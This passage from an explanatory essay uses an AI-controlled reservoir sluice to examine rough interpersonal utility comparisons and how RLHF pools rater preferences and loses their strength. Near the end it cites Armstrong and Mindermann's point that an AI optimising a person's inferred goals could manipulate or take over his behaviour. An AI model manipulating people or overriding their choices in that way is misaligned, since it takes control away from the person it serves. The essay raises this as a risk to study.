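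*w*<sub>Ana</sub> × (*u*<sub>Ana</sub>(*x*) − *u*<sub>Ana</sub>(*y*)) + *w*<sub>Ben</sub> × (*u*<sub>Ben</sub>(*x*) − *u*<sub>Ben</sub>(*y*)) > 0

for every remaining pair of weights. Only the ratio between the weights matters. If the AI can't rule out any ratio, the test approves only Pareto improvements. If it can rule out all but one, the test is Harsanyi's weighted sum. The mathematician Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes how Sen joined these two extremes with a scale from 0 to 1. Moving up the scale removes weightings, which adds verdicts without reversing any.

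Now suppose that several farmers like Ana have fields below the bank, and each gains 1 if the AI lowers the water. Ben's loss is worth between one-fifth and five times a farmer's gain. The AI can override Ben for six farmers but not for five, because at the upper limit his loss equals five farmers' combined gain.

| Upper limit on Ben's loss | Farmers it takes to override him |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
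| 5 | 6 |
| 100 | 101 |
| No limit | No number is enough |

The farmers don't have to be exactly alike. If each farmer's gain is at least a fifth of Ben's loss, the six gains together are at least six fifths of it.

The lower limit matters when the AI considers ruling in Ben's favour. His loss might be worth only 0.2, so the AI can't conclude that Keep is better even if there is just one farmer. It could conclude that only if there were at least six people like Ben.

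The AI can rank some pairs of options before it can rank others. Going from Half to Lower gives each farmer 0.4 and causes 30 per cent of Ben's total loss, so he loses at most 1.5. Four farmers gain 1.6, so the AI can rank Lower above Half. It still can't rank Lower above Keep, because going from Keep to Lower gives the farmers 4 in total, while Ben's loss could be anything from 0.2 to 5. Lower and Keep aren't tied, because any small extra benefit from low water would break a tie, whereas here a gain slightly above 4 could still be smaller than Ben's loss.

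### Between the limits

With one to five farmers, the method is inconclusive, but the AI still has to leave the sluice at some level. It could ask Ben more questions, including ones that don't require reasons, such as what else he would give up to keep the water high. If his answers lowered the upper limit from 5 to 3, four farmers would be enough to override him. The AI could also wait for better evidence, but Ben gets his way while it waits, and the ploughing season may end first.

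A third possibility is to lower the water for a week and see what happens. This is attractive if rain will refill the reservoir, but refilling it may not restore what Ben values. If he values the water because of a pair of nesting birds, a week could be long enough to drive them off, and he can't warn the AI about that if he doesn't know why he cares.

Pivato also argues that a planner who doesn't know what somebody wants can expect to do better by offering that person more options, because a larger set is more likely to contain the best one. The AI could therefore let Ben choose his own compensation. This doesn't help with the water level, because Ben would be choosing it for the farmers too.

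Whether more questions can close the gap depends on why the comparison is rough. Pivato compares the problem to ordering two distant events. In classical physics, one happened first unless they were simultaneous, but poor measurements may stop us from finding out which. In special relativity, if the events are far enough apart, there is no fact about which came first. Likewise, there may be an exact truth about how much Ben cares compared with a farmer, or there may be a true answer only when the difference is large. In the second case, some gaps would remain even if the AI knew everything about Ben.

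### How much rough comparisons settle

Even rough comparisons can rule out many options. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing £900. The Pareto test allows any division that uses all the money, even one that gives Ana everything. Now suppose that each doubling of a person's share adds the same amount to their utility, and that neither person's weight is more than twice the other's. Pivato's result for bargaining problems then eliminates every division that gives either of them less than £300. If the weights can differ by up to a factor of five, it still eliminates every division that gives either of them less than £150.

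Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, gives a more striking example, in which Sue has $2,047 and Juan has $128. A tax takes $1,023 from Sue, but only $385 reaches Juan, and the other $638 is lost to inefficiency. Pivato again assumes that each doubling of someone's money brings a similar benefit, but allows comparisons between Sue and Juan to be wrong by a factor of up to two. Juan's money doubles slightly more than twice, while Sue's falls by slightly less than half. If a doubling were worth exactly the same to both, his gain would be more than twice her loss, which is enough to cover the possible error. Any ranking that is consistent with these rough comparisons, is impartial between people and meets some consistency conditions must therefore favor the transfer.

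In this example, though, everyone's benefit from money follows roughly the same curve, and the planner knows its shape. Nobody has such a curve for Ben and the water.

Pivato's 2009 paper also gives a reason to use this test rather than some other cautious rule. Pivato proves that any ranking of gambles that is impartial, respects unanimity and meets a version of the expected utility conditions must agree with every verdict of the rough utilitarian ranking. Under mild conditions, these are the verdicts that hold on all the scales the planner can't rule out. A planner whose ranking meets Pivato's conditions can compare some of the gambles that the rough ranking leaves unranked, but can't overturn its verdicts.

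Some comparisons don't need utility numbers. In an example that Pivato borrows from Harsanyi, someone has a spare ticket to a Chopin concert. Isolde is a pianist who has complained for months about missing out, while Jack dislikes classical music but would rather go than be bored at home. Suppose Isolde without the ticket is worse off than Jack without it, and Isolde with the ticket is better off than Jack with it. Isolde then gains more from the ticket than Jack would, so she should get it.

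The same reasoning works for larger groups if we can pair every loser with a different winner in this way. But this requires at least as many winners as losers, so the rule couldn't approve a policy under which a wealthy 51 per cent lost a little money and a destitute 49 per cent gained a fortune. Pivato points out that the rule is less decisive than a simple majority vote.

### Averaging, and the two-envelopes problem

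Requiring every weighting to give the same result ignores how likely each one is. If the AI is 99 per cent sure that Ben barely cares, but can't rule out that his loss is worth 100, it still takes 101 farmers to override him. Averaging seems more sensible, but the result can depend on the unit, as in the earlier case where Ben was equally likely to care ten times as much as Ana or a tenth as much. The table shows how.

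| | Ana, in Ana's units | Ben, in Ana's units | Ana, in Ben's units | Ben, in Ben's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben cares ten times as much | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ben cares a tenth as much | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 1 |

The ratio between Ana and Ben in each case is the same in both units, but how much each case contributes to the average changes. In Ana's units, the total at stake is 11 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, so the first case dominates the average. In Ben's units, the second case dominates.

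This is a version of the two-envelopes problem. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. If yours contains *x*, the other seems equally likely to contain 2*x* or half of *x*, which averages 1.25*x*, so you should swap. But by the same argument, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat *x* as a fixed amount. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, *x* is £10 when swapping would double your money and £20 when it would halve it. In pounds, you are equally likely to gain £10 or lose £10.

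The AI can't make this correction because it has no unit that, like the pound, keeps its value in both cases. If it had a common scale and knew exactly where Ana's gain fell on it, Ana's units would be the right ones and Keep would win. If it knew Ben's loss exactly and was unsure only about Ana's gain, Lower would win. If one of them cared at level 10 and the other at level 1, but the AI didn't know which was which, each person's expected level would be 5.5 and the options would tie. The same odds about the ratio fit all three situations.

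Pivato proves a theorem in favour of averaging, but it assumes that a true scale exists and that the planner has the right probabilities for each possible scale. One of its axioms also requires the social value of an outcome to depend only on people's true levels of well-being. A given level then counts for the same amount whichever hypothesis is correct, which gives the planner the fixed unit that the AI lacks.

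The problem is especially serious in comparing animals with humans, because the range of plausible weights is so wide. Suppose someone thinks a hen's suffering is equally likely to matter as much as a human's or a thousandth as much. In human units, a hen averages about 0.5, so a hundred hens outweigh one human, and they would still do so if the chance of equality were only 1 per cent. But in hen units, a human averages about 500 and outweighs the hundred hens. Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, has discussed the problem in connection with whether moral weight depends on brain size.

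One solution is to fix the human unit, on the grounds that people know from their own experience what pain is like and are unsure only about the hen's. This is persuasive if the uncertainty is about what hens feel, but less so if it is about ethics, because a theory that counts brain size and one that doesn't may also disagree about how much a human's pain matters. The AI has no equivalent reason to fix either Ana's or Ben's unit.

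Another solution is to average the logarithms of the ratios and convert the result back to a ratio. The average of ten and a tenth is then 1 in either unit, which is a tie. But this method gives very little weight to very large ratios that are unlikely. If there were a 99 per cent chance that Ben's loss equalled a farmer's gain and a 1 per cent chance that it was a million times as large, the average would be only about 1.15. And if there were any chance that Ben didn't care at all, the average would be 0.

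A third solution is to use the range and variance rules to rescale the hypotheses instead of the people. If Lower and Keep were the only options, the AI would then follow the more probable hypothesis, no matter how much was at stake under the other one.

The choice of method makes a large difference to how many farmers it takes to override Ben, even if the AI's beliefs stay the same:

| Method, if Ben's loss is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0.1 | Farmers it takes |
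|---|---|
| Average in Ben's units | 1 |
| Average the logarithms | 2 |
| Average in a farmer's units | 6 |
| Require Lower to win in both cases | 11 |

The last method avoids the two-envelopes problem. Changing units multiplies both sides of a comparison by the same positive number, so it can't change which side is larger in either case. For an AI that has no defensible common unit, this seems a good reason to accept a method that reaches fewer verdicts.

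### Who sets the limits

The upper limit determines how well the method protects Ben, so it matters who chooses it. If six farmers want the water lowered, a developer who sides with them only has to argue for a limit of 5 instead of 6.

Some evidence constrains the choice. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that people already compare different minds when they compare themselves at different ages. Someone who judges that they enjoy playing the piano more now than as a teenager is comparing two people with different tastes, and someone deciding whether to get an education is choosing between possible future selves. If people can do this, they can probably also make some comparisons with others who resemble those selves. Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that it is hard to see how we could understand other people's minds without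 comparing them with our own.

These comparisons become less reliable as people become less alike. In one of Pivato's models, the possible error grows by a constant factor with each step of psychological distance. If that factor is 1.5, a comparison could be off by a factor of up to about 5 for someone four steps away and about 130 for someone twelve steps away. An AI that can't understand Ben's goal can't be confident that he is close to anyone it does understand, so it should probably use a wide range of weightings.

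A wide range protects Ben only because the water is already high and the AI leaves it there when it can't reach a verdict. If the water were low and people like Ben wanted it raised, each of their losses might count for as little as a hundredth of a farmer's, so it would take 101 of them to override one farmer. With high water, Ben also has a reason not to answer the AI's questions, because an honest answer might lower the limit.

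The AI could leave the limits to a jury. Pivato describes a rule under which each juror makes a complete set of comparisons and the planner accepts only those that all the jurors share. Accepting any comparison that two thirds of the jurors support would make it harder for one eccentric juror to block everything, but the accepted comparisons could form a cycle, as they can under majority voting.

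A jury can also be unanimous and wrong. Jurors drawn from the caste of Robbins's visitor might all agree that members of their caste get ten times as much satisfaction as other people. Sen also warns that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may adjust their desires to what seems possible. If Ben is used to losing disputes, he may protest only mildly, and jurors who judged by his protests would set the limit too low.

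Pivato uses a result by Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu to show that comparing people by measures such as health and income can contradict their own preferences, even if one person counts as better off than another only when they score higher on every measure. Suppose Ana would rather score 1 for health and 2 for income than 2 for health and 1 for income, and Ben prefers the opposite.

1. Ana with health 1 and income 2 is better off than Ana with health 2.01 and income 1.01, because she prefers it.
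2. Ana with health 2.01 and income 1.01 is better off than Ben with health 2 and income 1, because she scores higher on both.
3. Ben with health 2 and income 1 is better off than Ben with health 1.01 and income 2.01, because he prefers it.
4. Ben with health 1.01 and income 2.01 is better off than Ana with health 1 and income 2, because he scores higher on both.

Ana would therefore be better off than herself. The AI can avoid this contradiction by requiring a large enough lead on every measure, but the size of that lead depends on how much people's tastes differ, and the AI doesn't know Ben's tastes.

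### Whether large numbers always win

Under any finite limit, a large enough group can override Ben, however little each member gains. Suppose low water only saved each person a minute's walk, and Ben's loss could matter as much as 50,000 of those saved minutes. Overriding him would then take 50,001 walkers.

Someone could accept the verdicts in the examples that make rough comparisons attractive and still deny that saved minutes can add up to outweigh a serious loss. Pivato mentions taking money from the fabulously rich for the desperately poor, and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. In these cases, some individuals have far more to lose than anyone on the other side, just as a Roman who burned to death lost more than Nero gained.

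An AI could deny that enough farmers would always justify overriding Ben if it allowed that some desires might have infinite priority over others. Pivato's 2011 paper permits such utilities without endorsing them. If the AI couldn't rule out that Ben's desire had infinite priority over the farmers', no number of farmers would be enough. Even if Ben's choices between gambles showed that he doesn't put the water above everything else in his own life, his desire for it could still have infinite priority over the farmers' desires.

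A less extreme rule would borrow the idea of pairing losers with winners. The AI would override Ben only if at least one person clearly stood to gain more than he would lose. It could not override him to save other people a few minutes each, however many people there were, but it might do so to protect one farmer whose life was in danger. But it also could not override him for the sake of a thousand farmers who each had half as much at stake.

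## How AI training pools human preferences and loses their strength

Even a rough comparison requires some estimate of how much each party cares. Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which does not estimate how much anyone cares. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, pool the choices, and train the model to give the kind of answer people tend to choose. An AI at the sluice might have learned its priorities this way.

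### From choices to a reward model

Suppose the developers want the AI to know what to do when the reservoir is high, and they recruit raters from both shores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure, which here would go as follows:

1. The AI writes two answers to the same question. Answer X recommends keeping the water high, and answer Y recommends lowering it.
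2. A rater picks one of them, without giving a reason or indicating how much better it is.
3. The developers fit a reward model to everyone's choices. This is a function that scores answers by predicting which ones people prefer.
4. They train the AI to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it answered before.

The reward model usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(X) and *r*(Y) are the two scores, then

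*probability that a rater picks X* = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(X) − *r*(Y))</sup>)

The chance that X is chosen is even when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as X's score rises above the other. To find the scores, the developers calculate a loss for every recorded choice, log(1 + e<sup>−*gap*</sup>), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer is 2 ahead and 2.13 if it is 2 behind. Training adjusts the scores to make the total loss as low as possible. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, fits the same formula without a separate reward model.

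### Strength from consistency

If a single rater makes all the choices, the formula turns consistency into a measure of preference strength:

| How far one rater prefers X to Y | How often that rater picks X |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 6 | 99.8% |

Robbins thought no observation could put two people's satisfactions on one scale. How consistently people choose might look like a counterexample, if they choose more erratically when they care less. If Ben picks X 99.8 per cent of the time and Ana picks Y 82 per cent of the time, then by this measure he prefers X by 6 units and she prefers Y by 1.5.

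But each rater's number is measured in units of that rater's own inconsistency. If Ben cared ten times as much and his judgement were also ten times as noisy, he would choose each option just as often. A rater who reads carefully will seem to care more than one who skims. We can compare Ana's 1.5 with Ben's 6 only if we assume their judgements are equally noisy, and we can't check that from their choices.

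### What pooling does to the measurement

Even if we grant that assumption, pooling the raters destroys the measurement. Suppose 30 per cent of them are like Ben and prefer X by 6 units, while 70 per cent are like Ana and prefer Y by 1.5. Each rater compares the answers once. The first group picks X 99.8 per cent of the time and the second picks it 18.2 per cent of the time, so X wins

0.3 × 0.998 + 0.7 × 0.182 = 0.427

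or about 43 per cent of the comparisons. A reward model that treats all these choices as one person's puts Y ahead by about 0.29, because that is the lead that gives Y a 57 per cent chance of winning. But the average strength of preference is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1.5, which is 0.75 in favour of X. Anyone who wants the largest total should therefore choose X.

Recruiting more raters would not help, because very different populations produce the same result:

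| Raters | X wins | Average strength favours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers Y by 0.29 | 43% | Y by 0.29 |
| 30% prefer X by 6, 70% prefer Y by 1.5 | 43% | X by 0.75 |
| 58% prefer X by 1, 42% prefer Y by 6 | 43% | Y by 1.9 |

A rater can contribute at most one win per comparison, however much they care. If the 30 per cent preferred X by 60 units instead of 6, X's share of the wins would rise only from 42.7 to 42.8 per cent. If the other 70 per cent prefer Y by more than about 0.92 units, X can't win half the comparisons, no matter how strongly the 30 per cent prefer it.

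Training the AI on the scores can then magnify the error. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to the old probability times e<sup>*kr*</sup>, where *r* is the answer's score and *k* sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the two answers start out equally likely, Y's lead of 0.29 gives it a 57 per cent chance when *k* is 1 and a 95 per cent chance when *k* is 10. Many developers also replace several raters' labels with the majority's choice before fitting a model, which discards even the 43 per cent.

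Pooling does more harm when raters want different things than when they mostly agree and differ only by mistake. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey invited them to tell an AI how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent. Among those who asked for truthfulness, some wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. People also directly opposed each other on how human-like an AI should seem and whether it should have guardrails, and such disagreements would remain even if raters were more careful.

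### Borda scores

With more than two answers, pooled training ranks them by Borda score, the share of comparisons that an answer wins against a randomly drawn rival. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting method that Arrow's independence condition rules out. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that training produces this ranking, assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. When the training loss is at its minimum, each answer's predicted win rate must equal its actual win rate, since otherwise a small change in the answer's reward score would lower the loss. A higher reward score always brings a higher predicted win rate, so reward scores and actual win rates put the answers in the same order.

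As with the Borda count, the ranking of X and Y can depend on which other answers are on the list. Suppose the AI also writes an answer that recommends letting brine into the fields. Raters like Ben think this is exactly as bad as lowering the water, and raters like Ana put it 6 units below keeping the water high.

| Answers that raters compare | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 43% | 57% |
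| X, Y and the brine answer | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| X, Y and two wordings of the brine answer | 81% | 76% |

Nobody has changed their mind, but X now has the higher score. Language models can easily produce several wordings of one idea, so how often the AI happens to repeat itself affects whose preference prevails. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. It requires someone to define how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

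Real reward models must also score answers nobody has rated, so they rely on features that many answers share. This can make them worse than the Borda rule. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that, when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, common ways of fitting the weights can rank an answer above one that every rater prefers, in which case the AI would fail to make even a Pareto improvement.

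### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility people can lose because developers see only comparisons. They measure this loss as "distortion", which is the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve divided by the average utility of the model that training produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 3 means that, for some population, the best permitted model would provide three times the average utility of the trained one.

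They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry formula. The number β is the same for everyone and sets how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. The reservoir example fits this model if β is 6, raters like Ben give X a utility of 1 and Y a utility of 0, and raters like Ana give X 0 and Y 0.25. X's average utility is then 0.3 and Y's is 0.175, so an AI that always answers X achieves about 1.7 times the average utility of one that always answers Y.

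For large β, the bounds are roughly these:

| Method | Training can move the model freely | The model must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, if each rater makes one comparison | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | At least β, and at most of the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

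The exact figure behind the β/2 entries is (β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) ÷ (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>), or about 3.01 when β is 6.

To see why no method can do better, suppose that about 3 per cent of raters value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 97 per cent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. If β is 6, every answer wins half its comparisons, because the few enthusiasts exactly offset the many who mildly prefer something else. The special answer has three times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from these comparisons, and a guess from a long list of answers will almost certainly miss it.

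Nash learning from human feedback is named after the Nash equilibrium, not Nash's bargaining solution. It trains the AI through a game against a rival, without giving answers scores. A player wins a round if people prefer its answer, and the goal is a strategy that wins at least half the time against any rival. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, that strategy mixes the three. If one answer beats every other, the AI always gives that one. At the reservoir it would always answer Y, so people like Ben would do no better than under RLHF.

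Nash learning has an advantage over RLHF when the AI must stay close to its starting point. Suppose 99 per cent of raters value answer C at 1, A at one sixth and B at 0, while 1 per cent value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Raters nearly always compare A or B with C, and hardly ever with each other. If β is 6, A beats C 1.16 per cent of the time and B beats C 1.24 per cent of the time, because of the 1 per cent who value B. So B gets a slightly higher score than A. If the original AI almost never produced C, and training can't move it far enough to change that, RLHF pushes it towards B, although A's average utility is more than sixteen times B's. Nash learning would choose A, which people prefer to B about 72 per cent of the time.

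This example requires a large mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers the AI was already likely to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get without that mismatch. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse the mismatch and a form of RLHF that clips extreme rewards in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, and they describe RLHF in the subtitle as "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". The exponential loss is probably better read as a warning about how developers choose pairs of answers to compare than as a forecast for every chatbot.

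The assumption that utilities lie between 0 and 1 matters more for Ana and Ben. It is weaker than the zero-one rule because nobody has to use the whole scale, and raters like Ana reach only 0.25. But it still puts everyone on a common scale and caps how much anyone can care. If raters like Ben valued X at 10, the AI that answers Y would lose a factor of about 17, well above the bound of 3, and the raters' choices would hardly change. Kopec and Wang's Harvard teaching slides, *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, use distortion as an example of computer scientists taking interpersonal comparisons for granted. The slides quote a survey on distortion that calls the common scale "rarely disputed" and an economist who calls such comparisons "scientifically impossible".

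An AI that can treat people differently can avoid part of the problem. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the bound to every group on a list that the developers draw up in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. The method suits a chatbot that knows something about its user, but the reservoir can have only one water level, so Ana and Ben can't each have the answer that suits them.

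### Asking raters for more

Developers could recover some of the information lost with one choice per rater by asking each rater twice. Suppose each rater at the reservoir compares X with Y twice, answering independently each time. If everyone prefers Y by 0.29, about 18 per cent will pick X both times. If 30 per cent prefer X by 6 and 70 per cent prefer Y by 1.5, about 32 per cent will. The developers could use this difference to tell a mild consensus from a real split.

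Asking each rater the same question twice still wouldn't easily show developers which side cares more. If 58 per cent prefer X by 1 and 42 per cent prefer Y by 6, about 31 per cent would pick X twice, nearly the same as before, although the average strength now favours Y. Real raters would also remember their first answer. Halpern and colleagues therefore rely on further assumptions, such as that utilities depend on known features of the answers. Under mild assumptions of this kind, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the full mix of preferences in the population, so developers can optimise for average welfare or a more egalitarian goal.

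Asking raters to choose the best of three answers has a similar effect. Each choice shows that the same person prefers one answer to both of the others, which can't be learned from separate comparisons by different people. Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that, again under structural conditions, such choices make the preferences almost completely identifiable. Both remedies take raters a little more effort, but neither requires them to explain anything, which would suit Ben.

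Response times could add information about the strength of a preference without extra questions, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of shoppers who quickly skip a product they strongly dislike. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person comparing two answers accumulates noisy evidence at an average rate equal to the difference in utility, and chooses an answer when the total reaches its threshold. The choices alone, without their times, follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

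In this model, a rater with a gap of 6 takes on average about 40 per cent as long as one with a gap of 1.5. A rater with a gap of 60 takes a tenth as long as one with a gap of 6, although their choices are almost identical. Response times can therefore still help distinguish larger gaps from smaller ones when choices no longer do.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover a group's average strength of preference. The method counts each choice as 1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time, and takes the average. The paper proves that the result approaches the true average even if the raters are anonymous and each chooses only once. At the reservoir, it would approach 0.75 in favour of X. On simulated data and on records of people choosing between payoffs at different times, the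 method did as well as a version given the true threshold. An estimate based on choices alone stopped improving before it reached the true value, however much data was added.

The method assumes that all raters share the same threshold, meaning the amount of evidence they need before deciding. If Ben is cautious and needs more, his slowness will look like indifference. He may also hesitate because he doesn't understand his attachment to the water. Even a perfect record of his choices and response times wouldn't show how strongly he cares compared with other people, because multiplying his preference, his noise and his threshold by ten would leave his choices and times the same.

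*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption. Because people read at different speeds and some questions are harder than others, it compares response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those by the same rater. A reward model then learns larger reward gaps for the faster choices. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched a standard Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. But comparing times within one rater shows only which of that rater's preferences are stronger, not whether Ben cares more than Ana.

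### Welfare and limits on harm in four datasets

Developers could also fit a separate model of each rater's preferences and decide openly how to combine them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of doing this with real choices. They represent each person's preferences as a set of weights, one for each feature of the options. In a choice between two kidney patients, for example, the features include how long each has waited and how many years of life a transplant would add.

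They then summarise an AI's behaviour by its impact, which has one number per feature. For each question, they subtract one half from the AI's chance of picking the first option and multiply the result by the difference between the two options' features. They then average over all the questions. A person's welfare is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature, and zero is the welfare they would get if the AI tossed a coin. Because welfare is a weighted sum of the impact numbers, standard optimisation methods can find the AI with the highest average welfare, even if nobody's welfare may fall below some floor.

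If the only question is whether the AI should answer X or Y, the arithmetic for the reservoir is short:

| Protocol | Chance of X | Each of the 30% | Each of the 70% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 100% | 3 | −0.75 | 0.375 |
| Pooled RLHF | 43% | −0.44 | 0.11 | −0.055 |
| Follow a random person's preference | 30% | −1.2 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| Highest average, nobody below −0.3 | 70% | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
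| Highest average, nobody below 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The RLHF row uses a result proved by Wojtowicz and colleagues. If the AI faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, and answers with the probabilities it has learned, then pooled training leaves each person as well off as if the AI copied a randomly picked rater's choice on each question. Harder training would push the chance of X below 43 per cent. The next row shows a random dictatorship, which replaces the rater's sometimes erratic choice with what that person actually prefers. This method uses only which option each person prefers, so nobody has a reason to exaggerate, but it ignores how strongly they care.

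In theory, a random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care a great deal and most people weakly prefer the opposite. In the four datasets, the losses were smaller:

| Choices | What the options differed in | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost under a random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 features of the patients | 66 points | 15.7% |
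| Chatbot answers | 15 features drawn from the text | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 7 features of the recipients | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 20 types of character who might die | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss was larger where people were more evenly split. Participants often wanted opposite things in the trolley problems and the chatbot data, while in the kidney and food data they mostly agreed about which features counted in an option's favour but differed over how much.

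Some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers were worse off than under a coin toss, whether the AI used RLHF, used a random dictatorship or maximized average welfare. When choices were highly consistent, the random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly in all four datasets, with RLHF a distant second. Limits on individual harm prevented losses beyond the chosen floor, but they lowered average welfare, and stricter limits lowered it more. Protecting a small number of people caused most of this drop. When the researchers removed one of them from the data, everyone else did better.

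A floor of zero forces a coin toss at the reservoir because there is only one question and the two sides want opposite answers. The chatbot data contain many questions, so the AI can make up for a loss on one with a gain on another. Mathematically, a floor gives extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below it. Setting a floor is therefore another way of choosing the weights in Harsanyi's sum, and the developers have to defend the floor just as they would the weights.

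The estimated strength of each person's preferences again depends on how consistently they choose. In the kidney data, participants changed their answers to 6.9 per cent of repeated questions. Someone who changes their answers less often gets larger numbers and so counts for more in the average, even if they are only more attentive. The harm limits also fail to reflect how strongly people care if everyone has the same floor. For example, a floor set at a 5 per cent loss of each person's own best result doesn't depend on the units, but it protects someone with a trivial stake as firmly as someone with a great deal to lose.

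### Whether the AI may override the outvoted group

None of this justifies overriding the 30 per cent. The AI can't defend lowering the water by telling Ben that people like him care less, because the pooled choices would fit equally well if they cared more. A low distortion would only limit how much average utility the AI could lose by deciding against them. Response times or separate models of each rater could strengthen the case for one side, but only with an assumption about how people's noise and thresholds compare, and a reason to let the larger total decide.

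A majority can sometimes bind a minority that has accepted the vote, but the raters never accepted one. They were choosing the better of two answers, and nobody told them that they were voting on the water. The people an AI affects may also not be among its raters. In the kidney data, "welfare" means how closely the AI's allocation of kidneys matches what a participant would like, and the patients' own preferences are not counted.

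Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that RLHF already gives people different weights through the choice of who labels the answers, and they leave open who should make that choice. At the reservoir, the developers' choice of raters could matter as much as anyone's preferences. If they hired raters only from Ana's shore, the reward model would put Y ahead by 1.5 units instead of 0.29, so asking fewer people like Ben would make the AI more confident about lowering the water.

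## Goals people cannot state: extrapolating them or keeping options open

With gambles, prices and ratings, the AI infers what Ben wants from the choices he makes. This assumes that his choices serve his goals. But people misjudge facts, follow habits and give in to temptation, so the AI has to separate what Ben wants from the mistakes he makes in pursuing it, and it can't do that from his behaviour alone.

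### One behaviour, many possible goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents the person's goals by scoring each thing they could do in each situation. The planner turns those goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the AI already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, for any behaviour and any goals, some planner would turn those goals into that behaviour.

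Ben always asks for high water, for example, and at least three accounts of him fit:

| What Ben wants | How he pursues it |
|---|---|
| High water | He always picks what serves his goal |
| Low water | He always picks what defeats his goal |
| Nothing in particular | He asks for high water whatever his goals are |

If the AI believed the second account, it would lower the water for Ben's sake. The arbitrary units of Ben's utility function were a problem only when the AI compared him with someone else, but here it can't even tell which option he prefers.

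Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest account doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Reversing both Ben's goals and his planner takes only a couple of minus signs, so the account in which he always acts against his own goals is about as simple as the sensible one. The account in which he wants nothing needs little more than a list of what he does. A realistic account also has to include the size of each of his biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what he would pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue, less formally, that the accounts we find reasonable are more complicated than the absurd ones.

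People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, for instance that a man who keeps asking for high water probably wants it. An AI would need such assumptions too, and someone has to supply them.

Ben would not be safe from the AI even if it inferred his goals correctly. If he pursues them badly, an AI whose only objective is to achieve them can achieve them better by taking control of his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call it "overriding" when an AI pushes a person into acting against their own goals, as a manipulative advert does. This meaning is narrower than the one that covers opening a sluice against someone's wishes, but an AI could override Ben in both senses.

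### How far better assumptions help

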